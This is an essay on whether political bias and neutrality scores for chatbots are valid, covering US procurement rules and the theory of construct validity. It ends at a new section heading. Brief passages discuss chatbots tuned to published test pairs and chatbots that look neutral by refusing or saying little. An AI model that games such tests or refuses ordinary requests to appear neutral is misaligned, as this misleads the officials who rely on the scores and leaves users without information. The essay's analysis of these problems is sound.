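# The validity of political bias and neutrality metrics for chatbots

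## What political bias scores are and why they matter

A political bias score is a number that expresses how far a chatbot's answers lean towards one side in politics. Academic researchers have published such scores since early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. AI companies now report them for their own products, journalists use them to compare chatbots, and US federal agencies may ask for them before buying a chatbot. The scores come from quite different procedures, so the same chatbot can look balanced on one score and slanted on another.

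Most of the evidence concerns US politics and compares Democrats with Republicans. A chatbot that leans to one side on that scale may not lean that way by another country's standards. Opposing the death penalty, for example, is a left-leaning position in the US, but every member state of the European Union has abolished it, and the German constitution forbids it.

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

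A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Its replies come from a large language model, which has learned from a very large body of text how writing tends to continue. The text a user types is called the prompt. The company usually adds a system prompt before it, which contains standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that users seldom see. A system prompt might tell the model to stay out of contested political questions. Changing that instruction can change the chatbot's political behaviour overnight, even though the underlying model is the same. A score therefore describes a model together with its instructions on the date of the test. Researchers often access a model through its programming interface, without the public product's instructions, so they may be scoring a version that ordinary users never use.

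A chatbot can also answer the same prompt differently each time. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible continuation, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, gives the example of a chatbot that produces a thousand different stories from a single request.

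In a political test, this randomness works like sampling error in an opinion poll. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of replying "agree" to a statement and a 40% chance of replying "disagree". About four in ten testers who ask only once will record "disagree". A tester who asks 100 times and reports the share of agreement will usually get a figure between 50% and 70%. However, the wording of the statement can change the 60% itself, and repeating the question doesn't correct for that.

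### Four families of score

One question will do to show how the methods differ: should the death penalty be abolished?

Many of the earliest tests used political questionnaires written for people. The tester gives the model a statement, such as "The death penalty should be abolished", and a fixed set of replies from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A scoring key turns each reply into points, and the total over several dozen statements places the model on a left–right scale, just as it would place a voter. Replying "agree" to the death penalty statement adds a point to the left, and the test records nothing else about the model's answer on that issue.

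Other testers ask for the same piece of work twice, once for each side, such as a persuasive essay for abolishing the death penalty and another for keeping it. They record how the two answers differ, not which side the model would pick if it had to choose. If the model writes 600 fluent words for abolition but only 300 for keeping the death penalty, and opens the shorter essay with a warning about wrongful convictions, the pair counts as uneven.

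In automated grading, the tester asks the chatbot an open-ended question, such as one about the death penalty, in words a user might choose. A second language model then grades the reply against a written list of faults. These might include presenting an opinion as the chatbot's own, leaving out the case for keeping the death penalty, or adopting one camp's vocabulary, such as "state-sanctioned killing". The grader returns a mark, perhaps between 0 and 1, and the tester averages the marks over hundreds of questions. The method is cheap enough to use on thousands of answers, but the grader may itself be politically biased.

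In ratings by people, human raters replace the grader. The tester shows the reply about the death penalty to a group of Democrats and Republicans and asks each person which way it leans and how strongly. The score is either the average rating or the difference between the Democrats' and Republicans' ratings.

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot takes all four tests. When asked an open question, it gives both cases equal length and declines to pick a side, and the automated grader gives it nearly full marks. When it has to choose an answer on the questionnaire, it picks "agree" in eight runs out of ten. Its essay for abolition is somewhat better than its essay against. Republican raters notice that the balanced reply puts the abolitionist case first and gives it all the concrete examples, while Democratic raters see nothing wrong. None of the testers has made a mistake, but they have measured different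 things, and each could publish the result under the heading "political bias".

### The US executive order and the budget office guidance

Political bias scores matter outside research when companies and governments act on them. Companies can train a model until its score improves, so the choice of test helps shape the product. Since 2025, the scores have also played a role in US government purchasing, where contracts and payments are at stake.

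On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual requests truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models not to take any party's side or slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

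That last rule depends on intention and disclosure, and a score measures neither. A thousand answers about the death penalty may show a lean, but not whether someone at the company put it there or the model picked it up from its training text. Suppliers may meet the order's demand for transparency by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. The order sets no pass mark and names no test. Its only evidence of bias is three anecdotes, including one about an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier failed to comply and did not fix the problem, the supplier pays the cost of removing the system.

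The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, turned the order into instructions on 11 December 2025. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies must request four things from every supplier of a language model:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, meaning a summary of how the developer built and tested the product;
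- guides for users;
- a channel through which users can report outputs that violate the principles.

A card often contains test scores, but this list doesn't require suppliers to measure political bias. Bias tests appear on a second, optional list for agencies that decide they need more assurance. In that list, OMB suggests asking for the results and method of the supplier's own bias evaluations, such as tests that use mirrored requests, or "prompt pairs". It also suggests asking for benchmark scores that compare a model's behaviour on ambiguous and straightforward questions. The guidance expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise.

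Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for safeguards on government AI, considers the principles sound but their enforcement weak. Suppliers evaluate themselves, and they can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks while problems persist in real use. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the big developers already had contracts when the guidance came out. User complaints about slanted answers can go to the supplier alone. The objection about tuning also applies outside procurement, to any published test that a developer has reason to pass.

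### The charge that the order takes sides

Another complaint concerns the definition itself. The order describes DEI as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and says it includes critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism, but it names no dogma of the right. Yet Democrats and Republicans disagree about whether systemic racism shapes American life, and social scientists gather evidence on the question. A grader that followed the order's list would mark down a chatbot for treating the concept as credible, but would have no grounds in the list for marking down one that dismissed it out of hand. A commentator at Brookings, a Washington research institute, asked what freedom from such dogmas could mean in practice, since it surely could not mean that algorithms must favour discrimination. Critics could also point to Trump's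 own remarks on the day he signed the order. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), he said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

Hickok also alleges that the order has been enforced unevenly. A coalition that included the Center for AI and Digital Policy warned OMB that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, violated the order. The coalition cited outputs about a "white genocide" in South Africa and outputs doubting the death toll of the Holocaust. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok, including on a Defense Department platform available to more than three million military and civilian staff.

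The order applies only to what the government buys and advises caution about regulating models in the private market. OMB also left out the words "such as DEI" when it restated the neutrality principle, so its version could apply to dogmas of any political leaning. The criticism of the order's wording still seems to me hard to answer, because an agency that wants to know which dogmas the principle is aimed at has only the order's list to consult.

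### Changes during 2026

Departments have since written their own versions, which differ. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, contains a contract clause under which a system may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. That definition mentions neither DEI nor intention. Read literally, it covers false viewpoints too, which is hard to reconcile with the clause's demand for accuracy. The department also requires what OMB left optional. Suppliers must run and update documented tests for ideological bias, with prompt pairs where feasible, and must check every year that the system still complies. If they fail to correct a breach, the department may withhold payment.

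The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, moved the other way. It published a draft AI contract clause in March 2026 and, after heavy pushback from industry, issued a much revised draft in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that technology firms including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections in August, including to the phrase "unbiased AI principles".

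The final clause, effective from 19 October, mostly drops that phrase and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it instead requires "reasonable efforts" towards factual and objective answers. But the government keeps the right to run its own automated assessments for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. Suppliers have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias in the output, but the clause doesn't specify how to measure such an increase. Wiley (2026), in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, noted that GSA planned to add the clause to its main schedule of standing contracts on 6 November, with formal rulemaking to follow.

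The Pentagon has followed the order more closely. Its AI plan called for "benchmarks for model objectivity" as a primary buying criterion within 90 days. One critic in R Street's *Tech leader* called that deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem. On 20 October 2026 the department sent its buyers templates for applying the two principles and reminded them that compliance is mandatory. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the department's components may adapt the templates' wording to the risk of each purchase.

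Chatbots sold to the public may also come under scrutiny. In July 2026 the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that the policy could apply to companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government is not allowed to make itself the arbiter of truth.

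Under all these rules, an official has to interpret the test results. Suppose a supplier reports that its chatbot treated both prompts alike in 95 of 100 pairs. The chatbot may have written two good essays on the death penalty, one for each side. It may have answered both requests with the same three sentences about how complex the issue is, or refused both. Or its developer may have trained it on those very pairs. Any of these could produce the same score, so the official needs further evidence about the test to tell them apart. Specialists discuss this evidence under the term "construct validity".

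## How researchers establish that a test measures what it claims

A tester can observe a chatbot's answers but has to infer its political neutrality from them. Measurement specialists call the quality a tester wants to measure the construct, and the procedure meant to measure it the operationalisation. For the supplier whose chatbot treated 95 of 100 prompt pairs alike, the construct is neutrality. The operationalisation consists of the 100 pairs, the rule for deciding that two answers are alike, and the choice to report a simple percentage. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading that percentage as a measure of neutrality.

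### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists worked out the idea of construct validity in the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association was deciding what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. Some tests are easy to check. If an employer uses a block-manipulation test to pick workers, a psychologist can compare the scores with the workers' later performance. An anxiety test can't be checked this way, because every available indicator of anxiety, including a psychiatrist's opinion, is fallible too. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed checking such a test against a network of predictions.

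"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" describes a hypothetical test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means that two quantities have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step.) The test may measure proneness to anxiety, or it may measure academic ambition, since failing would probably upset ambitious students more. Further studies can separate the two explanations. In the example, scores also correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains all of these results, whereas a measure of ambition should correlate with social class and career aims.

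A slant score needs a similar network. The score should move right if an engineer instructs a chatbot to write as a Republican campaigner, and left if the instruction names the Democrats. Passages from the two parties' platforms should land at opposite ends of the scale. If an editor shortens an answer without changing its substance, the score should barely change.

Cronbach and Meehl cautioned that validity is a matter of degree, so a researcher should estimate how much of a score reflects the construct instead of declaring the test valid. They also warned that a validation study can persuade only people who accept its definition of the construct. If one psychologist defines aggressiveness as open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince one and not the other. People who define neutrality differently will have the same difficulty with a bias score,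 even if the statistics are good.

Computer scientists took up these ideas much later, mainly in research on fairness. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argued that many harms from automated decisions begin with a mismatch between a construct and how it is measured. One of its examples is software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software treated a patient's expected costs as a measure of need. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients it selected were Black.

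Jacobs and Wallach also examined a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a high-risk label meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then proved that such a program cannot meet both standards when the groups' reoffending rates differ. Jacobs and Wallach interpreted the dispute as a disagreement about what fairness is, in which the mathematics obscured a choice between values. A political bias score can also depend on an unstated choice between values, such as whether a chatbot should treat both parties equally or follow the evidence in every answer.

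StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test items), check whether a language model finds a stereotyped sentence more probable than a similar sentence without the stereotype. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) draw on a 2021 critique by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues to argue that both benchmarks go straight from a loose definition of "stereotype" to test items, which leaves it unclear what they measure. The paid online workers who helped build them had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Political graders must likewise decide whether a true statement that embarrasses one party counts as slant.

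### Reliability

A reliable test gives the same result each time if what it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a statistical model that scored the effectiveness of a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers rarely change that much in a year, so the measure was probably at fault.

To check that a political bias score is reliable, the tester should run the same prompts several times on the same version of the chatbot, then reword them slightly, then replace the grader or the raters, and report how much the score changes each time. A score that barely changes could still be invalid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains, in discussing language models as judges, that random error is a problem of reliability and systematic error a problem of validity. For example, a grader that marks down every long answer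 will produce very stable scores that all contain the same error.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between chatbots. Suppose the true slant of a group of chatbots has a standard deviation of 10 points, and random error has a standard deviation of 5. Reliability is then 10² / (10² + 5²), or 0.80. If developers make their products more alike and the true spread shrinks to 5 points, reliability falls to 0.50, even though the test is the same. Reliability therefore depends on both the test and the set of chatbots it compares.

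Poor reliability also hides agreement between measures. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, point out that an unreliable yardstick limits how well any new measure can appear to agree with it, a result that goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. The formula is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

If an automated grader has a reliability of 0.85, a panel of human raters has a reliability of 0.70, and their error-free slant scores would correlate at 0.80, the observed correlation will be about 0.80 × √(0.85 × 0.70) = 0.62. With a careless panel whose reliability is only 0.30, it drops to 0.40, and a reader might blame the grader for the raters' inconsistency. The formula assumes that the grader's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. If polished prose skews both sets of scores in the same way, they will correlate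 more strongly than the formula predicts, and correcting the observed correlation upwards for unreliability will overstate how closely the error-free scores agree.

It helps to know whether a measure is invalid or unreliable, because the remedies differ. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) notes that researchers may be able to reuse an invalid measure for another purpose, whereas an unreliable one may rest on sound ideas that need better execution. For example, a "slant" score that actually tracks hedging might work reasonably well as a measure of hedging.

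### Content

Evidence about content concerns whether a test covers the whole construct and nothing else. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways a test can fail at this. It can be too narrow and miss important parts of the construct, or too broad and pick up something irrelevant, such as reading ability in a test of historical knowledge.

A test with 30 questions on abortion, guns and immigration would be too narrow to measure political bias in general. Users also ask about tariffs, zoning and foreign wars, and they ask for summaries, speeches and letters as well as opinions. The tester should first define the range of topics and tasks to cover, then sample from it. Questions borrowed from another test reflect the choices of the people who wrote them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition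 that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's success on AIME would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

Researchers also need to justify how they combine answers into a score. If a chatbot leans ten points left on guns and ten points right on trade, its average slant is zero, the same as that of a chatbot with no lean on either issue. Researchers who average the answers assume that opposite leans cancel out, which may suit a study of overall partisanship but not a user who asks only about guns.

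Messick also described "construct-irrelevant easiness", which raises the scores of people who already know the test material. A developer can produce it by training a chatbot on published prompt pairs. Cronbach and Meehl suggested checking what else coaching improves. If a pupil's schoolwork improves along with the test score, there is some reason to think the test measures intellectual ability, but there is little if only the score improves. An agency could apply this to the supplier with 95 matched pairs by writing 100 new pairs on other issues and keeping them secret until the test. A fall from 95 to 70 would suggest that the chatbot had learned the published pairs.

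### Convergent and discriminant evidence

If two methods measure the same construct, their results should agree. This agreement is called convergent validity, and it is most informative when the methods have little else in common. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed reliability and validity on one continuum, from agreement between very similar methods (reliability) to agreement between very different ones (validity).

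Many checks on AI measures test reliability more than validity. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) describes a "construct-validity check" for a score of how empathetically chatbots support their users. A language model had produced the score from a detailed list of criteria. Four other language models then gave 50 of the conversations a single overall mark each, without seeing the criteria. Their average correlated 0.75 with the original score, and the individual models ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. The result shows that the score does not depend on one model or one list, but not that distressed people would find the same replies supportive, because language models may favor the same kinds of answers. A check on a political grader should therefore include human raters from more than one party.

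A test should agree with other measures of the same construct, but it should also distinguish that construct from related ones. This second property is called discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske described a 1930s test of "social intelligence" that lacked it. The test's parts correlated no better with one another than with parts of a general mental test, so researchers had no evidence that social intelligence was separate from what the general test measured.

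They proposed measuring several constructs by several methods and comparing all the correlations. The table below shows this approach for slant and inclusiveness, each scored by an automated grader and by human raters. Inclusiveness is how far an answer represents the range of reasonable views in terms that their holders accept. A higher slant score means less slant, so a high score is good on both scales. The figures are invented correlations across several hundred answers in two imaginary tests, A and B. In both tests, the grader's scores have a reliability of 0.85 and the raters' scores 0.70.

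| Scores compared (invented data) | What they share | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Slant by grader and slant by raters | Construct | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Inclusiveness by grader and inclusiveness by raters | Construct | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Slant by grader and inclusiveness by grader | Method | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Slant by raters and inclusiveness by raters | Method | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Slant by grader and inclusiveness by raters | Neither | 0.24 | 0.17 |
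| Slant by raters and inclusiveness by grader | Neither | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Campbell and Fiske would look first at the top two rows, where different methods measure the same construct. These values must be well above zero and exceed all the values below them, and Test A meets both conditions. The 0.62 for slant is the value from the worked example above, so the true correlation, without random error, is about 0.80. The smaller values further down don't count against Test A, because slanted answers often do leave out the other side's views, and so the two constructs are related.

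In test B the high values are in the wrong rows. The grader's marks for slant and inclusiveness correlate at 0.81, close to the maximum that their reliability allows, so the grader is giving almost the same mark twice under two names. The raters do much the same with a different mark of their own. Perhaps the grader rewards hedging and the raters reward a friendly tone. Correcting for unreliability raises the agreement on slant only from 0.21 to 0.27. Someone who published the grader's slant marks alone would have no way of noticing any of this. (Campbell and Fiske also required the constructs to be related in the same pattern under every method, which takes at least three constructs to check.)

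Campbell and Fiske found a real case resembling test B when they reanalysed a 1934 study of schoolchildren. The study measured courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school in two ways, through classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but their ratings of a trait correlated with test scores for the same trait at 0.16 at most. The word-association test was very unreliable, which explains part of this low correlation, but correcting for it with Spearman's formula still gives values below 0.30. The children probably formed a general opinion of each classmate and used it to rate all four traits. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and it could easily raise people's ratings of a fluent, courteous chatbot.

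A simpler discriminant check tests whether a score correlates with properties of an answer that should not affect it. Cronbach and Meehl reasoned that if a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is defined as independent of that knowledge, then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant. The same holds for a slant score that correlates 0.40 with answer length, if length has no bearing on slant.

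Li and colleagues ran a check like this on a measure of gratitude in online comments. The measure was stable, with a reliability of 0.85 across eight versions of the procedure. But the comments' topics alone accounted for 78% of the variation in the score, and "Yeah thank you" followed by an insult counted as grateful. The 78% probably overstates the problem, because the topic variables came from word counts, and the word "thanks" is good evidence of gratitude as well as a sign of topic. The score also slightly improved predictions of human judgments even after the researchers controlled for topic, length and style. A slant score might show the same ambiguity, because conservatives and progressives prefer different subjects and words. Comparing answers to the same question removes much of this ambiguity.

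### Predictive evidence

A valid score should predict something outside the test. In the healthcare case, the fault in the measure was revealed when Black and white patients with the same expected costs were found not to be equally healthy. A political bias score could predict how a chatbot treats real users' requests, whether supporters of one party complain more about the chatbot, or whether its users' opinions drift in one direction. Researchers have to choose the outcome beforehand, because if they check enough outcomes, some will correlate with the score by chance.

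Developers use scores to decide whether a change to a model has worked, which requires a more demanding kind of prediction. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) treats construct validity as whether a causal question stays the same when a researcher replaces the real outcome with a stand-in. Suppose retraining cuts a chatbot's slant by 20 points on the grader's scale, but raters from both parties see no difference. Before retraining, the grader's scores may have closely matched the raters' scores. They stopped being a valid substitute once the developer began to train against the grader, so a validation study done before then doesn't establish that the grader's scores are valid for the new model.

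### Consequences

Messick argued that anyone judging a test must also look at what happens when people use it, and at whether any bad consequences come from a flaw in the test. If a pupil fails a history test because the questions are hard to read, the test is at fault. If the pupil fails because they know no history, the measurement is sound, and what to do about it is a matter of policy. Similarly, a neutrality test is at fault if an agency drops a chatbot because the grader counted a well-supported but unwelcome fact as slant, but not if the agency drops it for real partisanship.

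Tests also change the behaviour of the people whose work they measure. Jacobs and Wallach report that school districts used the teacher scores to decide on resources and even dismissals, which encouraged teachers to teach to the test. A developer under similar pressure might find that the easiest way to get a good neutrality score is to build a chatbot that says little about politics. Someone validating the score should therefore check whether answers become less informative as scores rise.

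Some measurement specialists object that counting a test's side effects as part of validity overloads the concept, because a thermometer is no less accurate when someone misuses the reading. Messick acknowledged the complaint but replied that values are part of a score's meaning from the start. This is hard to deny for "bias", since the word already implies a fault. The disagreement is partly about terminology, and an agency that rewards a score needs to know about the side effects either way.

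### How often AI researchers gather this evidence

Bean and colleagues reviewed how authors justify language model benchmarks. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445, which 29 experts then assessed.

- 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested.
- 53.4% offered some evidence or argument for construct validity.
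- 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for a similar quality.
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

Sampling error matters even for simple scores. If the supplier's 100 prompt pairs are a random sample of such requests, 95 matched pairs are compatible with a true rate of about 89% to 98%, so a competitor with 92 may be just as good.

Most papers in the review had a single main reviewer, and when two people assessed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate. The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests published by companies, which include some of the most prominent political ones. It also counted arguments for a design along with actual tests of it, so 53.4% is not a pass rate.

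Li and colleagues applied stricter criteria to 17 influential papers that measure abstract social qualities in text, and their results were bleaker. They rated whether each paper provided each kind of evidence fully, partly or not at all. Eleven papers fully demonstrated reliability, but only one fully demonstrated convergent validity, one predictive validity and none discriminant validity. The sample is small, and these papers mostly compute similarities between numerical representations of texts, so the counts do not carry over to chatbot tests. Li and colleagues also had no independent second coder to check their judgments. Still, a similar pattern is plausible for political scores, because a tester can check reliability by rerunning the same program, while discriminant evidence requires a second construct and a second method.

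Wallach and colleagues propose a sequence of steps that would make such gaps easier to see. Researchers start with the background concept, which is everything people understand by a word such as "neutrality". They narrow it to an explicit definition that names observable signs, then build instruments to detect those signs, and only then collect measurements. Keeping the definition separate lets people who cannot read code help debate it. For example, a voter can say whether a neutral answer must give both parties equal space, but would struggle to find that assumption in a scoring program. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that the full procedure takes work, and they ask for stronger evidence when more depends on the result. By that standard, a score used in a government contract needs more support than one in an exploratory paper.

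### Whether methods made for people apply to models

Most of these methods were developed to study people, and Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute "of people". A sceptic can argue that the methods do not transfer to language models. A psychologist can infer an attitude from a few answers because people's attitudes are fairly stable and related in known ways, but a language model may agree with a statement and then reject a paraphrase of it. Human exams seldom repeat a question in several wordings, as Bean and colleagues note, so a test borrowed from them can miss this inconsistency. A model may also have been trained on the test and its scoring key.

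Tests of chatbots are also harder to validate statistically than tests of people. Psychologists can test thousands of people who grew up separately, but only a few dozen major chatbots exist, and they learned from much the same text. With 20 chatbots, an observed correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.83, even assuming the chatbots are independent of one another. Collecting thousands of answers from each chatbot would not solve this, because a grader can rank answers well and still rank chatbots badly.

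Wallach and colleagues accept part of the objection. They warn against naively giving models tests designed for people, and they defend only the process of defining a concept, measuring it and checking the measurement. Messick had already extended the principles of validity from people to scores for institutions, objects and the quality of artistic products. Social scientists have also measured media bias for decades without assuming that newspapers have personalities.

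The objection is strong against reading a questionnaire total as a model's ideology, because that reading assumes the model has something like a voter's convictions. It is much weaker against a score for the slant of written answers, because researchers can check that score against the judgments of people who read the answers. They have to do this checking on chatbots, since evidence that a questionnaire works well on American voters does not show that it works on language models. Wallach and colleagues argue that researchers should examine validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context, and for a chatbot, a new model or a rewritten system prompt may be enough to create one.

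## What neutrality, informedness and inclusiveness mean for a political answer

A researcher can validate a neutrality score only for a stated meaning of neutrality, and at least five meanings are in use. A neutral chatbot might take positions halfway between the parties, treat both sides alike, express no opinion, give the same mix of answers as the public, or give answers that opposing groups both accept. A chatbot can meet some of these standards and fail others. Meeting any of them also does not make an answer informed (accurate, relevant and complete enough for the user to understand the issue) or inclusive of the range of reasonable views.

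### Five meanings of neutrality

The midpoint between the parties is the easiest standard to compute. If a questionnaire places the Democrats at −10 and the Republicans at +10, a chatbot at zero is equally far from both. But the midpoint is itself a political position. Someone who wants abortion to be legal only in the first 15 weeks disagrees with many people on both sides, and a chatbot that recommended this compromise would be taking part in the argument. An early version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy barred writers from presenting an intermediate view as the neutral one. The midpoint also moves when a party does. If the Republicans shift to +20, the chatbot has to shift to +5, even if the evidence on every issue hasn't changed.

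Equal treatment, or even-handedness, does not use the scale. It holds that matched requests from opposing sides should get help of equal quality, whichever side is right. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people should choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own place in society. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to defend symmetry between political groups. The weakness is that the two requests may not deserve the same answer. If the evidence favours one side's factual claim, two equally confident essays make the other side's claim look better supported than it is.

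A chatbot that expresses no opinion leaves users free to make up their own minds, which matters when one product talks to millions of people. However, writers can favour a side without stating an opinion, through how they select and order facts. A stricter standard, forbidding any influence on political views, would produce what Stray and colleagues call a "pathological" chatbot, because the chatbot would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind.

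Matching public opinion has democratic appeal because no company decides which views deserve a hearing. By this standard, if 60% of adults favour a carbon tax, a chatbot that has to choose should favour it in about 60% of runs. But each user would still get a one-sided answer, with the side decided by chance. The tester also has to choose a public, such as American voters, the product's users or the whole world, and any of these groups can be wrong about a fact. Stray and colleagues note that researchers who compare chatbots with survey results, or with the zero point of a political test, have not argued that either benchmark is neutral.

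Their own standard is acceptability to opposing groups. They look for the answer that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible, which they call maximum equal approval. They reason that approval tests neutrality directly, because the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people who disagree, as a mediator must. The standard also needs no left–right scale and could work in any country. This is useful even in the US, where their participants' views on labor unions and the death penalty hardly followed the general liberal–conservative divide.

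However, people may approve of a falsehood that suits them. Stray and colleagues expect each side to object to the other's misleading claims, which would make answers more accurate, but they leave this for future studies to test. Such objections would not correct a mistake that both sides share. Critics of formal equality also argue that giving a powerful group and a weak one equal weight preserves the status quo. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule gives a small minority as much say as a large majority, and that people often disagree about which side holds the power.

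A developer can aim at one of these standards and measure another. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see its chatbot Claude as fair, which is a standard of acceptability, but its published test measures even-handedness, or equal treatment. Equal treatment may well lead to acceptance but doesn't guarantee it.

### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no system can fully achieve it. Moderate views are political positions too. Silence favours the stronger side, as a neutral country's inaction often does in an international conflict. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everyone shares. No one can fully verify neutrality either, because a decision's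 consequences are uncertain and its maker's intentions are hard to know. The technical obstacles are that people select the training data and rate the model's answers, and that a model that is balanced on average can still give slanted individual answers.

These arguments are convincing against neutrality towards every value at once, but weaker against a narrower claim, such as that a chatbot wrote two essays of equal quality. Fisher and colleagues themselves allow that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the underlying values. Wikipedia answered the same objection in its early policy by disclaiming any "view from nowhere". It assumed only that a writer can describe a dispute in a way the main participants accept as fair, and treated this as an empirical question.

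Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. The first four in the table concern a single answer, the next three concern the general behaviour of one system, and the last concerns the whole market.

| Approximation | What it involves | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot openly declines to answer | The user gets no help, and refusing only one side's requests creates a slant |
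| Avoidance | The chatbot gives related information but no direct answer | Users may be confused or frustrated |
| Reasonable pluralism | The chatbot presents all reasonable views | Answers grow long, and someone has to decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | The chatbot labels a slanted answer as slanted | The content can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | The chatbot responds alike whoever asks and whichever party the question concerns | Answers are generic and may all share one slant |
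| Reflective neutrality | The chatbot mirrors the user's own leaning | Users see fewer opposing views |
| System transparency | The developer documents the system's leanings | Users who know of a bias can still be swayed by it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different leanings compete | Users meet contradictory answers and perhaps more misinformation |

Refusal and avoidance (which other researchers call evasion) are both ways of declining to answer. Fisher and colleagues rate both as fair but as bad for users' freedom to get the information they choose. They also rate refusal as unhelpful and warn that it could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Under their framework, a chatbot can therefore become more neutral by giving people less information.

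Some approximations on the list also conflict with each other. Uniform neutrality requires the same answer for everyone, while reflective neutrality requires a different answer for each political leaning. Calling one chatbot "closer to neutrality" than another therefore makes little sense until the tester has said which approximation counts.

Neutrality is sometimes the wrong aim. When Fisher and colleagues asked models about principles from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they considered a direct answer appropriate. GPT-4o answered directly in 64.6% of cases, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8% and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Both models date from 2024. Someone with a different view of where neutrality should stop could score the same answers differently. In an article from Stanford's business school, Hall, who studies how users perceive slant,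 advises companies to decide which values they consider non-negotiable.

### Wikipedia's way of weighing views

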